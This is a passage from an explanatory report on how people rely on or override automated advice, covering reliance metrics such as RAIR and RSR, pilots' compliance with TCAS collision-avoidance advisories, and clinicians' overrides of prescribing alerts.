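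The last column of the table does not show this second effect, because students accepted the system's silence, when it was correct, about equally often with the perfect and the false-alarm-prone systems. Dixon and colleagues detected the effect only because they gave students another task, and performance on it suffered when students' attention moved to the gauge. A study of reliance therefore needs to measure checking, for example through eye movements or performance on a second task.

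Each group had only about eight students, and the faulty alarms were very poor. Results from driving studies are less consistent. According to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, some simulator studies found that false alarms reduced compliance, while others found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. In the paper's second experiment, participants ignored the warnings whether or not they were fairly reliable.

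Some people would have done what the alarm asked anyway. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* presents a definition from research on clinical reminders that allows for this:

effect of the warning = chance of a necessary action with the warning − chance of it without the warning

If doctors order a necessary test 70% of the time without a reminder and 80% of the time with one, the reminder has added 10 percentage points, even though doctors complied with it 80% of the time. A negative difference, called reactance, means the reminder made people less likely to do what was needed.

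### Why most overrides can be correct

When dangers are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that one case in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a system detects 99% of dangers but also raises an alert in 5% of safe cases. In 100,000 cases, the results are:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 99 | 1 |
| Safe | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 99 of the 5,094 alerts (about 2%) are true. A user who dismissed every alert would be right 98% of the time but would miss every danger the system detected.

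A more careful user might dismiss 4,900 alerts, including 10 true ones. Although 99.8% of these overrides are correct, the user has still dismissed about a tenth of the true alerts. A study should therefore report both the share of overrides that are correct and the share of true alerts that users override.

Better detection would barely change the share of alerts that are true, which would still be about 2% even if the system caught every danger. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise that share to about 17%.

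Overriding an alert can also be a bad decision even when the alert turns out to be false. There are about 50 false alerts for every true one here. If users can't tell them apart, they should act on every alert whenever missing a danger is more than about 50 times as harmful as responding unnecessarily.

### Recording the first answer

When a system gives advice, researchers can often find out what the user would have done without it by asking. In the judge-advisor design, a person gives an initial answer, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. Researchers can derive several measures by comparing the two answers and the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for all the measures below except weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people shift their answer towards the advice.

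| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | final answers that match the advice ÷ all final answers |
| Switch fraction | switches to the advice ÷ cases where the first answer differed from it |
| Weight of advice | (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate) |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | switches to correct advice ÷ cases where the advice was right and the first answer wrong |
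| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | correct first answers kept ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong |

Weight of advice measures how far someone moves a numerical estimate towards the advice they receive. If someone first guesses that a car is worth £10,000, sees advice of £14,000 and settles on £13,000, the weight is 3,000/4,000 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If the first guess equals the advice, the weight is undefined.

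Only RAIR and RSR depend on whether the advice was right. RSR is the rate of justified overrides, and 1 − RAIR is the rate of unjustified ones.

#### A worked example

Take 100 cases in which a user's first answer conflicts with the advice, and exactly one of the two is right:

| | Switches to the advice | Keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right (60 cases) | 45, now right | 15, still wrong |
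| User right (40 cases) | 16, now wrong | 24, still right |

RAIR is 45/60 = 0.75 and RSR is 24/40 = 0.60. The user gets 69 answers right, compared with 60 for someone who always takes the advice and 40 for someone who never does. Of the 39 overrides, 24 are justified.

The switch fraction is 61%, but a much better or much worse user could have the same fraction. Someone who switched in 61 cases chosen at random would get about 52 right. Someone who switched in all 60 cases where the advice was right, and in one other, would get 99 right. At worst, a user could switch in all 40 cases where the advice was wrong and in 21 where it was right, and get only 21 right.

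The agreement fraction is even less informative, because it also counts cases where the user and the system agreed from the start. Adding 200 such cases would make it 261/300 = 87%.

#### Following more advice or choosing better

Interventions often raise RAIR while lowering RSR, which means people follow more advice without getting better at judging it. In one task in Tsuchiya and Baba's study, some participants had three AI advisers to help them predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. When all three advisers agreed, RAIR was 0.90 and RSR was 0.21. When the advisers were split, RAIR was 0.46 and RSR was 0.60. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar trade-off when explanations included examples.

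*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides a user's losses into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the advice too often or too rarely overall. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. In the worked example, suppose the best possible use of the available information would give 85 right answers, or 84 if the user had to switch exactly 61 times. The user who got 69 right then lost one answer by switching at the wrong rate and 15 by switching in the wrong cases, so urging this user to trust the system more would help very little.

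Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The main calculation exaggerates how much better people could have done, because it compares them with an ideal user who in effect had hindsight, but Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions.

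#### Designing the comparison

Asking people for a first answer could itself change their behaviour, because it makes them think before they see the advice. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues that tested this on predictions of whether defendants would be re-arrested. Accuracy did not clearly differ between people who answered first and people who saw the advice immediately, which is reassuring but covers only one task.

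The alternative is to assign people at random to different versions of the advice and compare the groups. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, did this with 320 people, who predicted incomes or school results. Adding a neutral explanation made participants follow the AI's predictions more often but didn't significantly change their accuracy. Further analysis suggested that they had become more willing to follow both right and wrong predictions. This design can show the explanations' average effect, but unless participants also answer before seeing the advice, it can't show whether a particular person who matched the AI was persuaded or already agreed.

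Tsuchiya and Baba did not control when their advisers agreed, so the unanimous cases may have differed from the others in difficulty. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* avoided this problem in its experiment on used-car prices. An AI made one judgement of each car from its photographs and another from its specifications, and the researchers selected cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two judgements agreed. When the judgements agreed, showing them made participants more willing to accept the advice, even though it was no more likely to be right than when they disagreed.

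The AI in an experiment should not be far better at the task than the participants. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews and found that even an ideal user could hardly have improved on the AI alone. The experiment was therefore unlikely to show complementarity, where a person and an AI together outperform either one alone.

Finally, the study needs many cases, because only those where the user and the system disagree count towards the measures. Suppose users are right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, the system is right on 80%, and their errors are unrelated. The user is then right and the system wrong in 14% of cases, so it takes about 286 questions to get 40 chances to observe a justified override. Even with 40, an RSR of 0.60 has a 95% uncertainty interval from about 0.45 to 0.75. The interval would be wider if the answers came from only a few people, because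 one person's answers tend to be similar.

### Measuring adherence to a set

For a recommendation set, the obvious measure is how often the final answer is on the list. But someone who picks at random from sixteen labels will land inside an eight-label set half the time without looking at it. A simple correction, similar to ones that statisticians use for agreement between raters, is

corrected adherence = (observed adherence − expected adherence) ÷ (1 − expected adherence)

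With 16 possible labels, random picks would fall within an eight-label set 50% of the time. If people choose from that set 90% of the time, adherence corrected for chance is (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.80. Random picks would fall within a two-label set only 12.5% of the time, so the same 90% gives (0.90 − 0.125)/0.875 ≈ 0.89.

Random picking is a weak comparison because people know something about the answer and the set usually contains it. It would be better to give the same cases to a second group without the sets and count how often their answers fall inside them. If 85% of those answers do, compared with 90% when people see the sets, the corrected value is only 0.33, meaning that showing the sets removed a third of the answers that would otherwise have fallen outside them. The selective-disclosure experiments with photographs and emails would need this correction before anyone could compare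 how readily people followed advice in the two tasks.

Even corrected adherence does not measure whether the set helped. Suppose a photograph shows a dog, the user first says "wolf", and the set is dog, cat and bear. A user who switches to "cat" has adhered to the set and is still wrong. RAIR for sets should therefore count only switches to the right label, among cases where the first answer was wrong and the set contains the right label. RSR should count how often users keep a right answer that the set omits. Researchers also need to record cases where the user changed a right answer in the set to another label in the set, because measures based only on conflicts between the user and the set would miss this harm.

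When the set is binding, users can choose only from it, so adherence is always 100% and uninformative. It is more useful to compare their final answers with those that they, or a randomly chosen group, give without the set.

### Choosing where to collect evidence

No single setting gives a researcher everything needed to judge overrides:

| Setting | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
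| Laboratory task | whether a change to the advice causes better or worse overriding | often uses lay people with little at stake |
| Simulator | how trained users respond to rare dangers under a realistic workload | few participants, who may expect an emergency |
| Usage logs | how often users override in real work, and in which situations | usually no first answer, and often no known right answer |
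| Expert review | whether particular overrides were reasonable | reviewers may disagree or judge with hindsight |

Laboratory tasks usually make errors and dangers far more common than they are in real life. The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment faced a failure in every second trial. At a rate of one in 1,000, a session of 80 trials would have a 92% chance of containing no failures. Researchers can stage the rare event for a trained crew in a simulator, but the crew is probably more alert there than on a routine flight.

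Usage logs record a lot of natural behaviour, but their entries can be misleading. If a doctor dismisses an alert and then orders the test it recommended, the log may still record an override. The radar records that Londner and Moss used had a similar limitation, since an aircraft's path shows whether it climbed but not whether the pilot had seen the other aircraft. Where it is safe, a designer can make logs much more useful by randomly withholding some advice and comparing decisions made with and without it.

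Expert reviewers can judge whether an override made sense given what the user knew. They should see the record as it stood at the time, without the outcome and preferably without the user's decision. They should also review cases where the user followed the advice, because a review of overrides alone can't find wrong advice that users accepted. Rare mistakes are easy to miss in a small sample. If 2% of overrides are wrong, a random sample of 100 has about a 13% chance of containing none of them, so it makes sense to sample more heavily where a mistake would be serious.

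### How inconsistent current practice is

The 2026 review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* examined 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. They used a mixture of measures:

| Measure | Studies using it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement fraction | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 |

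Twenty of the 22 studies used lay people or crowdworkers, and seven used a simulated AI. Most recorded participants' first answers in at least some experiments. Almost all covered single interactions, so they provide little evidence about how reliance changes as people get to know a system. The review also found that researchers had barely explored how to measure appropriate reliance on generated text, which often has no single right answer.

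The review identified three ways of classifying the same behaviour, and their labels can conflict. Suppose a user starts with a wrong answer and switches to correct advice. This is appropriate reliance under the traditional view, correct AI reliance under the approach behind RAIR and RSR, and "beneficial over-reliance" under a third approach, which is based on how far technology dominates its users. If the user's first answer and the AI's advice are both wrong and the user changes nothing, the case is over-reliance under the traditional view, but RAIR and RSR exclude it.

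Even studies that use the same term may divide by different totals. In the worked example, the user gave up a right answer for wrong advice 16 times. The review's formula for over-reliance divides this by all 100 conflicts, which gives 16%. Dividing by the 40 conflicts in which the advice was wrong gives 40%. If researchers publish all four counts (45, 15, 16 and 24 in the example), readers can calculate either figure and compare it with other studies.

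## How pilots respond to collision-avoidance advisories

The main figures for pilots' compliance with TCAS advisories range from 38% to almost 97%, depending on how researchers measured it. They analyzed radar recordings, asked pilots about their responses, and observed airline crews in a simulator.

### What the crew has to do

Pilots have five seconds to respond to the first resolution advisory (RA) in an encounter. They have two and a half seconds to respond to any later one, according to EUROCONTROL's safety study *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017). IATA and EUROCONTROL's guide for airlines, *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2020), lists the other steps. Unless the aircraft can fly the advisory automatically, the pilot disconnects the autopilot and changes vertical speed smoothly and promptly. The crew follows the advisory even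 if a controller has instructed otherwise, and notifies the controller. If the advisory calls for a climb when the aircraft is about to land, the crew abandons the landing. After TCAS announces that the conflict is over, the crew returns to its assigned altitude.

International rules let a crew deviate from an advisory only if following it would endanger the aircraft. Stall, wind-shear and ground-proximity warnings therefore take precedence. Unlike the FAA's advice, the international rules make no exception when the crew can see the other aircraft, whatever the weather or class of airspace. EUROCONTROL explains that a pilot has little chance of working out in the time available whether the aircraft they see is the one that triggered the advisory, or where it is heading.

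Pilots can badly misjudge the relative altitude of an aircraft they see. In one case from the same study, a regional jet's pilot was advised to climb because of an ultralight aircraft. The pilot thought the ultralight was already above the jet and descended to pass beneath it, but it was 200 feet below the jet. The two aircraft came within about 130 metres horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

### How one crew can defeat the advice to both

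A crew that rejects an advisory must still never manoeuvre against it. When both aircraft have TCAS II, the two units exchange messages so that one crew gets an upward advisory and the other a downward one. Whether each advisory works then depends on what the other crew does.

Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude, 20 seconds from their closest approach. The first crew descends as advised at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Ignoring the time it takes to respond, the outcome depends on the second crew:

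| Second crew | Vertical separation after 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| Climbs at the same rate, as advised | 1,000 feet |
| Stays level | 500 feet |
| Descends at the same rate | 0 feet |

Ignoring the advisory loses half the separation, and doing the opposite loses all of it.

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on crossing paths at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Moments later, TCAS advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. Either plan could have worked if both crews had followed it, but the controller did not know what TCAS had advised.

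TCAS can reverse its advice if one crew does not follow it. However, according to EUROCONTROL, version 7.0 failed to reverse an advisory if two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically, which can happen when both descend together. Version 7.1 can reverse in this situation if at least ten seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four remain before the closest approach.

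*TCAS RA Survey*, an online summary, describes two incidents from 2011 that show how much still depends on the crews. Over Switzerland, a business jet's crew followed a controller's instruction to descend during a climb advisory, as the Tupolev's crew had done. The jet passed an airliner with 50 feet of vertical and about 1.1 kilometres of horizontal separation. In the other, one crew ignored a climb advisory and kept descending. The second crew had correctly begun to descend, and TCAS reversed that crew's advisory to a climb.

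### What the radar recordings show

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection, and serviceability* (Michalski and Drozdowski, EUROCONTROL, 2022) analyzes twelve months of radar recordings from the busy airspace of western and central Europe. The recordings cover more than nine million flight hours and contain 1,256 first advisories, about one for every 7,000 hours. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get one roughly every ten years.

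When TCAS issues a resolution advisory, the aircraft's transponder can send the details to the ground. The researchers compared these messages with the aircraft's vertical speed. They kept the 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, but could not score 144 of them because the messages did not give the speed limit. Their first method put each response into one of four classes:

- followed, if the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed
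- too weak, if it had not changed speed enough
- opposite, if it was moving in the wrong vertical direction
- excessive, if it had gone beyond the required speed

| Response | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds | After 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 58% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 11% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 11% |
| Excessive | 4% | 11% | 20% |

The later columns include only advisories that lasted that long, so they cover 875 and 706 responses instead of 1,032.

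The 34% figure alarmed the international federations of air traffic controllers and airline pilots, which warned their members in IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!* that pilots had responded to a third of advisories by manoeuvring in the opposite direction. But most of those pilots had probably not finished responding.

About two-thirds of the advisories were instructions to level off, which TCAS typically issues when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast towards its assigned altitude. The standard response is to begin within five seconds and accelerate at 0.25 g, which changes the vertical speed by about 480 feet per minute every second. If an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute, a typical speed in these cases, a pilot who waits the full five seconds and then responds perfectly is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute eight seconds after the advisory. The first method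 could count this as an opposite response.

Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second method, which allows for the five-second delay, the time the aircraft needs to change speed, and errors in the radar data. It counts a response as opposite only if the vertical speed has changed in the wrong direction. After eight seconds, 55% of pilots were following the advisory, 31% were responding too weakly, 9% were not responding, 4% were responding too strongly and 1% were going the opposite way. After twelve seconds, 54% were following it, so the improvement between eight and twelve seconds disappears once the scoring allows for normal response time.

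The researchers thought the first method probably overcounted opposite responses, but wanted data from the aircraft themselves to confirm this. A later scoring program, the *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool*, uses only the second method.

#### Climbing and descending

The second method does not remove every cause for concern. The table shows the share of advisories that pilots followed:

| Advisory | First method, 8 seconds | First method, 12 seconds | Second method, 8 seconds | Second method, 12 seconds |
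|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level off | 43% | 63% | 65% | 62% |
| Climb or descend | 24% | 26% | 31% | 26% |

By either method, pilots followed at most about a third of the advisories to climb or descend, and allowing more time did not increase that share. By the second method, after eight seconds another 39% were moving in the right direction but too slowly, and 23% had not responded. Of 22 aircraft in level flight that received an advisory to climb, 15 showed no response.

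These advisories probably matter more than level-off advisories, because an aircraft told to level off is often about to do so anyway, 1,000 feet from the other aircraft. Pilots also responded poorly when the first advisory changed. The second advisory called for a climb or descent in 29 cases, and pilots followed it in only nine.

According to the study's summary, compliance increases vertical separation, but the evidence is thin. In close encounters with a single descend advisory, average separation was 407 feet when pilots followed it (four encounters), 295 feet when they responded too weakly, and 60 feet when they went the opposite way (two encounters). For one kind of level-off advisory, separation was greater after "opposite" responses (872 feet) than after correct ones (615 feet), presumably because many of those aircraft were going to level off safely anyway.

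#### What radar cannot show

The radar system updated its data every four seconds and the messages had no time stamps, so an advisory may have started up to four seconds before the recorded time, which matters when the test comes after only eight seconds. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020) note in *What's Going On Up There?*, an article about the study's first edition, that flight recorders would give more detail but airlines typically do not share their results.

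Radar also can't show why a pilot responded as they did. A "too weak" response could come from a pilot who misread the display, was obeying a controller, could see the other aircraft or had a ground-proximity warning. Some of these are legitimate reasons to depart from an advisory. By the first method, pilots followed only four of 28 climb advisories above 29,000 feet. Sightings near the ground therefore can't fully explain why pilots ignore advisories, though many people in aviation assume this happens mainly at low altitude, where pilots can more easily see other aircraft.

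A compliance rate also leaves out aircraft that cannot get resolution advisories. Of the 122,068 airline flights in two weeks of the same recordings, 1.4% had no working TCAS. Another 0.6% spent at least five minutes above 10,000 feet with the system set to give only traffic advisories, in most cases probably because the crew had selected the wrong setting.

The recordings date from before October 2020, so the study can't show whether newer training or automation has improved matters since.

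### Why pilots depart from an advisory

EUROCONTROL surveyed pilots online to learn why crews do not always follow advisories, with support from IATA, the airlines' trade association. The 3,800 respondents came from about 90 countries, and 36.5% had experienced a resolution advisory in the previous five years. Of those who answered the next question, 14.7% had been involved in at least one advisory that the crew did not follow, or did not follow precisely. EUROCONTROL estimated from the answers that crews did not follow about 11% of advisories.

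The survey figure is far lower than the radar figures, but they may be compatible. By the second radar method, 10% of pilots either did not respond or went the opposite way. Many of the 31% who responded too weakly may have believed they were following the advisory, and so would not have reported a failure to follow it. Pilots may also have been unwilling to report breaking a rule, even in an anonymous survey.

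The survey also supports the second method's low figure for opposite responses. Of the pilots who described what happened when a crew did not follow an advisory, 46% reported no manoeuvre, 35% too little, 13% too much and 6% a manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Six per cent of the 11% of advisories that crews did not follow is less than 1% of all advisories.

The 131 pilots who gave a reason most often mentioned these:

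| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| The pilot saw the other aircraft or avoided it visually | 45% |
| The advisory ended before the pilot could respond | 15% |
| The ground was too close | 11% |
| The pilot did not trust the system | 5% |
| The aircraft was on a parallel approach or near a closely spaced runway | 5% |
| A controller had given a conflicting instruction | 4% |

EUROCONTROL judged that crews might have had a legitimate reason in about 38% of the cases where they did not follow an advisory, such as being close to the ground or receiving a very short advisory. In 73% of the remaining cases, crews did not follow the advisory because they had seen the other aircraft. Crews were also less likely to follow advisories below 3,000 feet, where 46% of the advisories they did not follow occurred, compared with 13% of those they followed.

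The survey found that the type of advisory made no difference to whether pilots followed it, but the radar study found a large difference in how often they followed level-off advisories and advisories to climb or descend. The radar result seems more reliable on this point, because pilots judge their own responses leniently or may not remember them accurately after several years.

Pilots who reported departing from an advisory were slightly less likely to say their response was tested every year, at 84% compared with 90% of those who reported following one. They were also more likely to know beforehand that a simulator session would include an advisory, at 58% compared with 46%. EUROCONTROL takes this to mean that pilots react better in real encounters if their training is unannounced. This is plausible, but airlines that run unannounced exercises may also train their pilots better in other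 ways. Only about 30% of respondents had practised crossing advisories, which require a pilot to climb or descend through the other aircraft's altitude.

### Two figures from the same simulator

*Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) summarises a series of experiments with airline pilots in a simulator that combined a cockpit with air traffic control. A controller directed each aircraft within a busy stream of arrivals at Dallas–Fort Worth, and the researchers urged pilots to use their best judgement to resolve conflicts with other traffic. On average, pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration, but they complied fully in only 68% of runs.

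Both figures can be true because most lapses were short. A single brief lapse keeps a run from counting as full compliance but hardly changes the average. If both figures cover the same runs, pilots in the 32% of runs without full compliance still complied for about 89% of the duration on average.

The radar study measured something else again. Suppose a pilot gets a 30-second advisory to climb, reaches the required speed after nine seconds and eases off three seconds too early. The same flight gets these results:

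| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| First radar method, after 8 seconds | Too weak |
| First radar method, after 12 seconds | Followed |
| Share of duration, allowing nine seconds to respond | 90% |
| Full compliance | No |

The simulator measure probably made some allowance for response time. Otherwise, a pilot who took five seconds to respond to a 30-second advisory could score at most 83%.

Pilots in a simulator are also probably more alert than those on a routine flight, who may not have seen a resolution advisory for years. The 96.6% is therefore weak evidence of how often real crews respond promptly. The radar snapshots don't show much about how well crews comply over a whole advisory.

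### What improves compliance

Pritchett and Fleming compared three remedies. Changes to the traffic display had no significant effect, a training programme was effective, and automatic execution had mixed results.

An earlier simulator study suggests that some display changes can help. *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) examined aircraft approaching closely spaced parallel runways and found that pilots agreed with the alerting system significantly more often when the display was consistent with it. If a display makes the other aircraft look harmless by one standard while the system issues an alert by another, the pilot has a reason to doubt the alert. Adding more information would not necessarily remove that conflict.

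Clearer wording may also prevent mistakes. In version 7.0, the spoken advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" did not make clear what the pilot should do, and some pilots increased their vertical speed when they should have reduced it. Version 7.1 replaced it with "Level off, level off". The radar researchers assumed that all the aircraft had version 7.1, and using their second method, they found almost no opposite responses to level-off advisories. They had no comparable figures for the old wording, so they could not measure how much the change helped.

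#### Training for conflicting information

*Training pilots for collision avoidance within a realistic operating context* (2015) describes a programme in which pilots practised with conflicting information from TCAS and air traffic control, the kind of conflict that led to the Überlingen collision. After the training, compliance with advisories increased when pilots faced such conflicts. A conventional exercise gives no practice in choosing between the two sources, because the pilot expects an advisory and nobody contradicts it.

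Pilots can also respond too strongly. Sudden manoeuvres have injured passengers and crew, and an aircraft that climbs or descends too far can come into conflict with a third aircraft. *Reducing Aggressive Responses to TCAS* (Fleming, Pritchett and colleagues, 2013) found fewer overly aggressive responses among pilots who had completed a training programme designed partly to prevent them. The trained and untrained pilots were in separate experiments, so other differences between the experiments may have contributed.

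#### Letting the autopilot respond

*Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?* (Pritchett, 2014) describes Auto-RA, a function that connects TCAS to the autopilot. If the autopilot is on, it carries out any advisory that requires a change of vertical speed.

Airbus offers a similar function. When an advisory requires a climb or descent, the autopilot aims for a vertical speed 200 feet per minute beyond the required one, which makes it easier for the crew to check the response. If the pilot is flying by hand, the instruments show how to carry out the manoeuvre. According to EUROCONTROL, the function was available for every Airbus type except the A340 by 2017. In 2020, IATA and EUROCONTROL still described it as the only case in which TCAS was connected to the autopilot. The radar study found no clear difference in compliance between Airbus and Boeing aircraft,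 but it did not separate Airbus aircraft with this function from those without it.

Airbus has also developed an autopilot function that can prevent some advisories. After a traffic advisory, it can slow an aircraft's climb or descent as the aircraft approaches its assigned altitude, so that TCAS no longer predicts a collision with traffic 1,000 feet beyond. This could remove many level-off advisories that crews find unnecessary, and crews might take the remaining ones more seriously.

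In Pritchett and Fleming's experiments, Auto-RA raised the share of runs in which pilots complied fully. But in a crossing climb, which takes the aircraft up through the altitude of the traffic it is avoiding, pilots complied for a much smaller share of the advisory's duration with automation than without it.

One possible reason is that pilots can disconnect the autopilot, and they have a strong motive to do so in a crossing manoeuvre because it first takes them towards the other aircraft. In a case from the EUROCONTROL study, a Boeing 777 crew got a crossing-descend advisory because of a small jet climbing from below. The captain feared that descending would bring the aircraft closer, so the crew levelled off. The two aircraft passed with only 100 to 200 feet of vertical separation.

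Crossing advisories make up less than 2% of the total, according to *TCAS pilot training issues*, a bulletin from IFALPA, the airline pilots' federation. Average compliance could therefore rise even if pilots followed far fewer crossing advisories. For example, if automation raised full compliance from 68% to 90% for other advisories but lowered it from 68% to 20% for crossing ones, the overall rate would still rise to almost 89%. An airline that installs the function should check compliance with crossing advisories separately and train crews for them.

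The pilots' and controllers' federations advise crews to keep the autopilot connected during an automatic response but to monitor it closely. Crews still have to decide when to disconnect it. *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories* (2015) uses TCAS as an example of a wider problem: as automation takes over routine actions, its safe use depends increasingly on people's judgement about when to switch it off.

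## How clinicians override alerts and recommendations

Prescribing software interrupts doctors many times a day, whereas an airline pilot may get one resolution advisory in ten years. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied primary care clinicians who typically received more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year. The clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts. In some experiments, however, doctors have followed AI advice that was plainly wrong.

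### How a prescribing alert works

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software compares the order with the patient's record, including allergies, other drugs, age and kidney function. If a rule matches, the software halts the order and shows an alert. The doctor can agree with the alert or override it and let the order go ahead, often by picking a reason from a menu.

The rules cast a wide net. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined a year of allergy alerts at a 1,306-bed hospital in Alabama, where the software looks for three kinds of match:

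| Match | Example | Share of alerts | Overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definite: same drug | penicillin ordered, penicillin allergy recorded | 9.7% | 98.7% |
| Probable: same drug class | codeine ordered, morphine allergy recorded | 65.8% | 99.0% |
| Possible: same allergen group | furosemide ordered, Bactrim allergy recorded | 24.5% | 98.7% |

In 2023 the system produced 101,492 of these alerts for 9,111 patients, and prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. They overrode alerts almost as often when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening (98.5%) as when it was not (98.9%).

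Many of these alerts were probably unnecessary. In 70% of cases the patient had received the same drug before, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts. The lower figure is easier to defend, because a dose given before the allergy was recorded may have caused the reaction. Even the later doses are only indirect evidence of safety, since the study did not check how patients reacted to them.

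The reasons doctors select are little help in judging an override. The most common one in Alabama was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", at 42.8%. Physicians there told the researchers informally that they often expect a false alarm and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. Prescribers at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts and gave no reason for 37.7%, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. Inpatient orders there triggered more than three alerts per drug.

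### How many overrides are justified?

In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug-drug interaction alerts and calculated an average override rate of 79.8%. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The share of overrides judged inappropriate varied far more, from 3.2% to over 90%.

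A study of six intensive care units at one US hospital shows how much depends on the type of alert. Staff there received 24,231 alerts and overrode 88.5%. Two pharmacists then reviewed 2,448 of the overridden alerts, using criteria set in advance, and judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies, gives the breakdown:

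| Alert type | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | 97.1% | 87.5% |
| Dose | 96.8% | 43.9% |
| Drug interaction | 91.9% | 82.0% |
| Allergy | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Unsuitable for older patients | 2.3% | 14.3% |

Staff overrode dose alerts and kidney alerts about equally often, but more than half of the dose overrides were mistakes. They accepted nearly all the alerts about older patients, perhaps because these were the most specific to the patient. The few overrides of these alerts were mostly mistakes.

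Possible or definite drug injuries followed 16.5 of every 100 overrides that pharmacists judged inappropriate, compared with 2.7 of every 100 they judged appropriate. This suggests that their judgements reflected real differences in risk. But only four of the 56 injuries were definite, and the others could have had another cause, such as the illness that put the patient in intensive care.

Some of the wide variation between studies probably comes from how reviewers judge overrides. "Will monitor" is among the most common reasons doctors give for an override, and it is a good reason if someone then does the monitoring. A reviewer who accepts this reason without checking will approve more overrides than one who looks in the patient's notes for a follow-up blood test.

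### Too many alerts, or too few worth reading?

High override rates are usually blamed on alert fatigue, but researchers rarely say how they would recognise it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one defined alert fatigue in measurable terms, as the number of alerts. They propose identifying it by a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes.

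One explanation for overrides is that doctors have limited time and attention, so the more alerts they get, the less carefully they read each one. Another is that most alerts are irrelevant to the patient, in which case even a well-rested doctor with only one alert to read would dismiss it. A third possibility is that people gradually stop noticing a familiar message.

Ancker and colleagues tested some of these ideas on records from 112 clinicians, covering almost 1.3 million reminders about care such as vaccines and screening. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. At that rate, a clinician with 40% repeats would accept about a third fewer reminders than one with 20%.

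The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, which counts against the simplest version of the overload explanation. Clinicians who received more drug alerts also accepted more reminders.

Irrelevant reminders would explain these results at least as well. A doctor who declined a reminder in March probably had a reason, and the reason may still apply in June. Patients who trigger many reminders also tend to have several illnesses, and routine advice may suit them less well. The study compared clinicians with one another and did not change what any of them saw, so it can't separate the two explanations.

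There is less evidence that clinicians become less responsive to an alert the longer it is in use. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. However, Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which the response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

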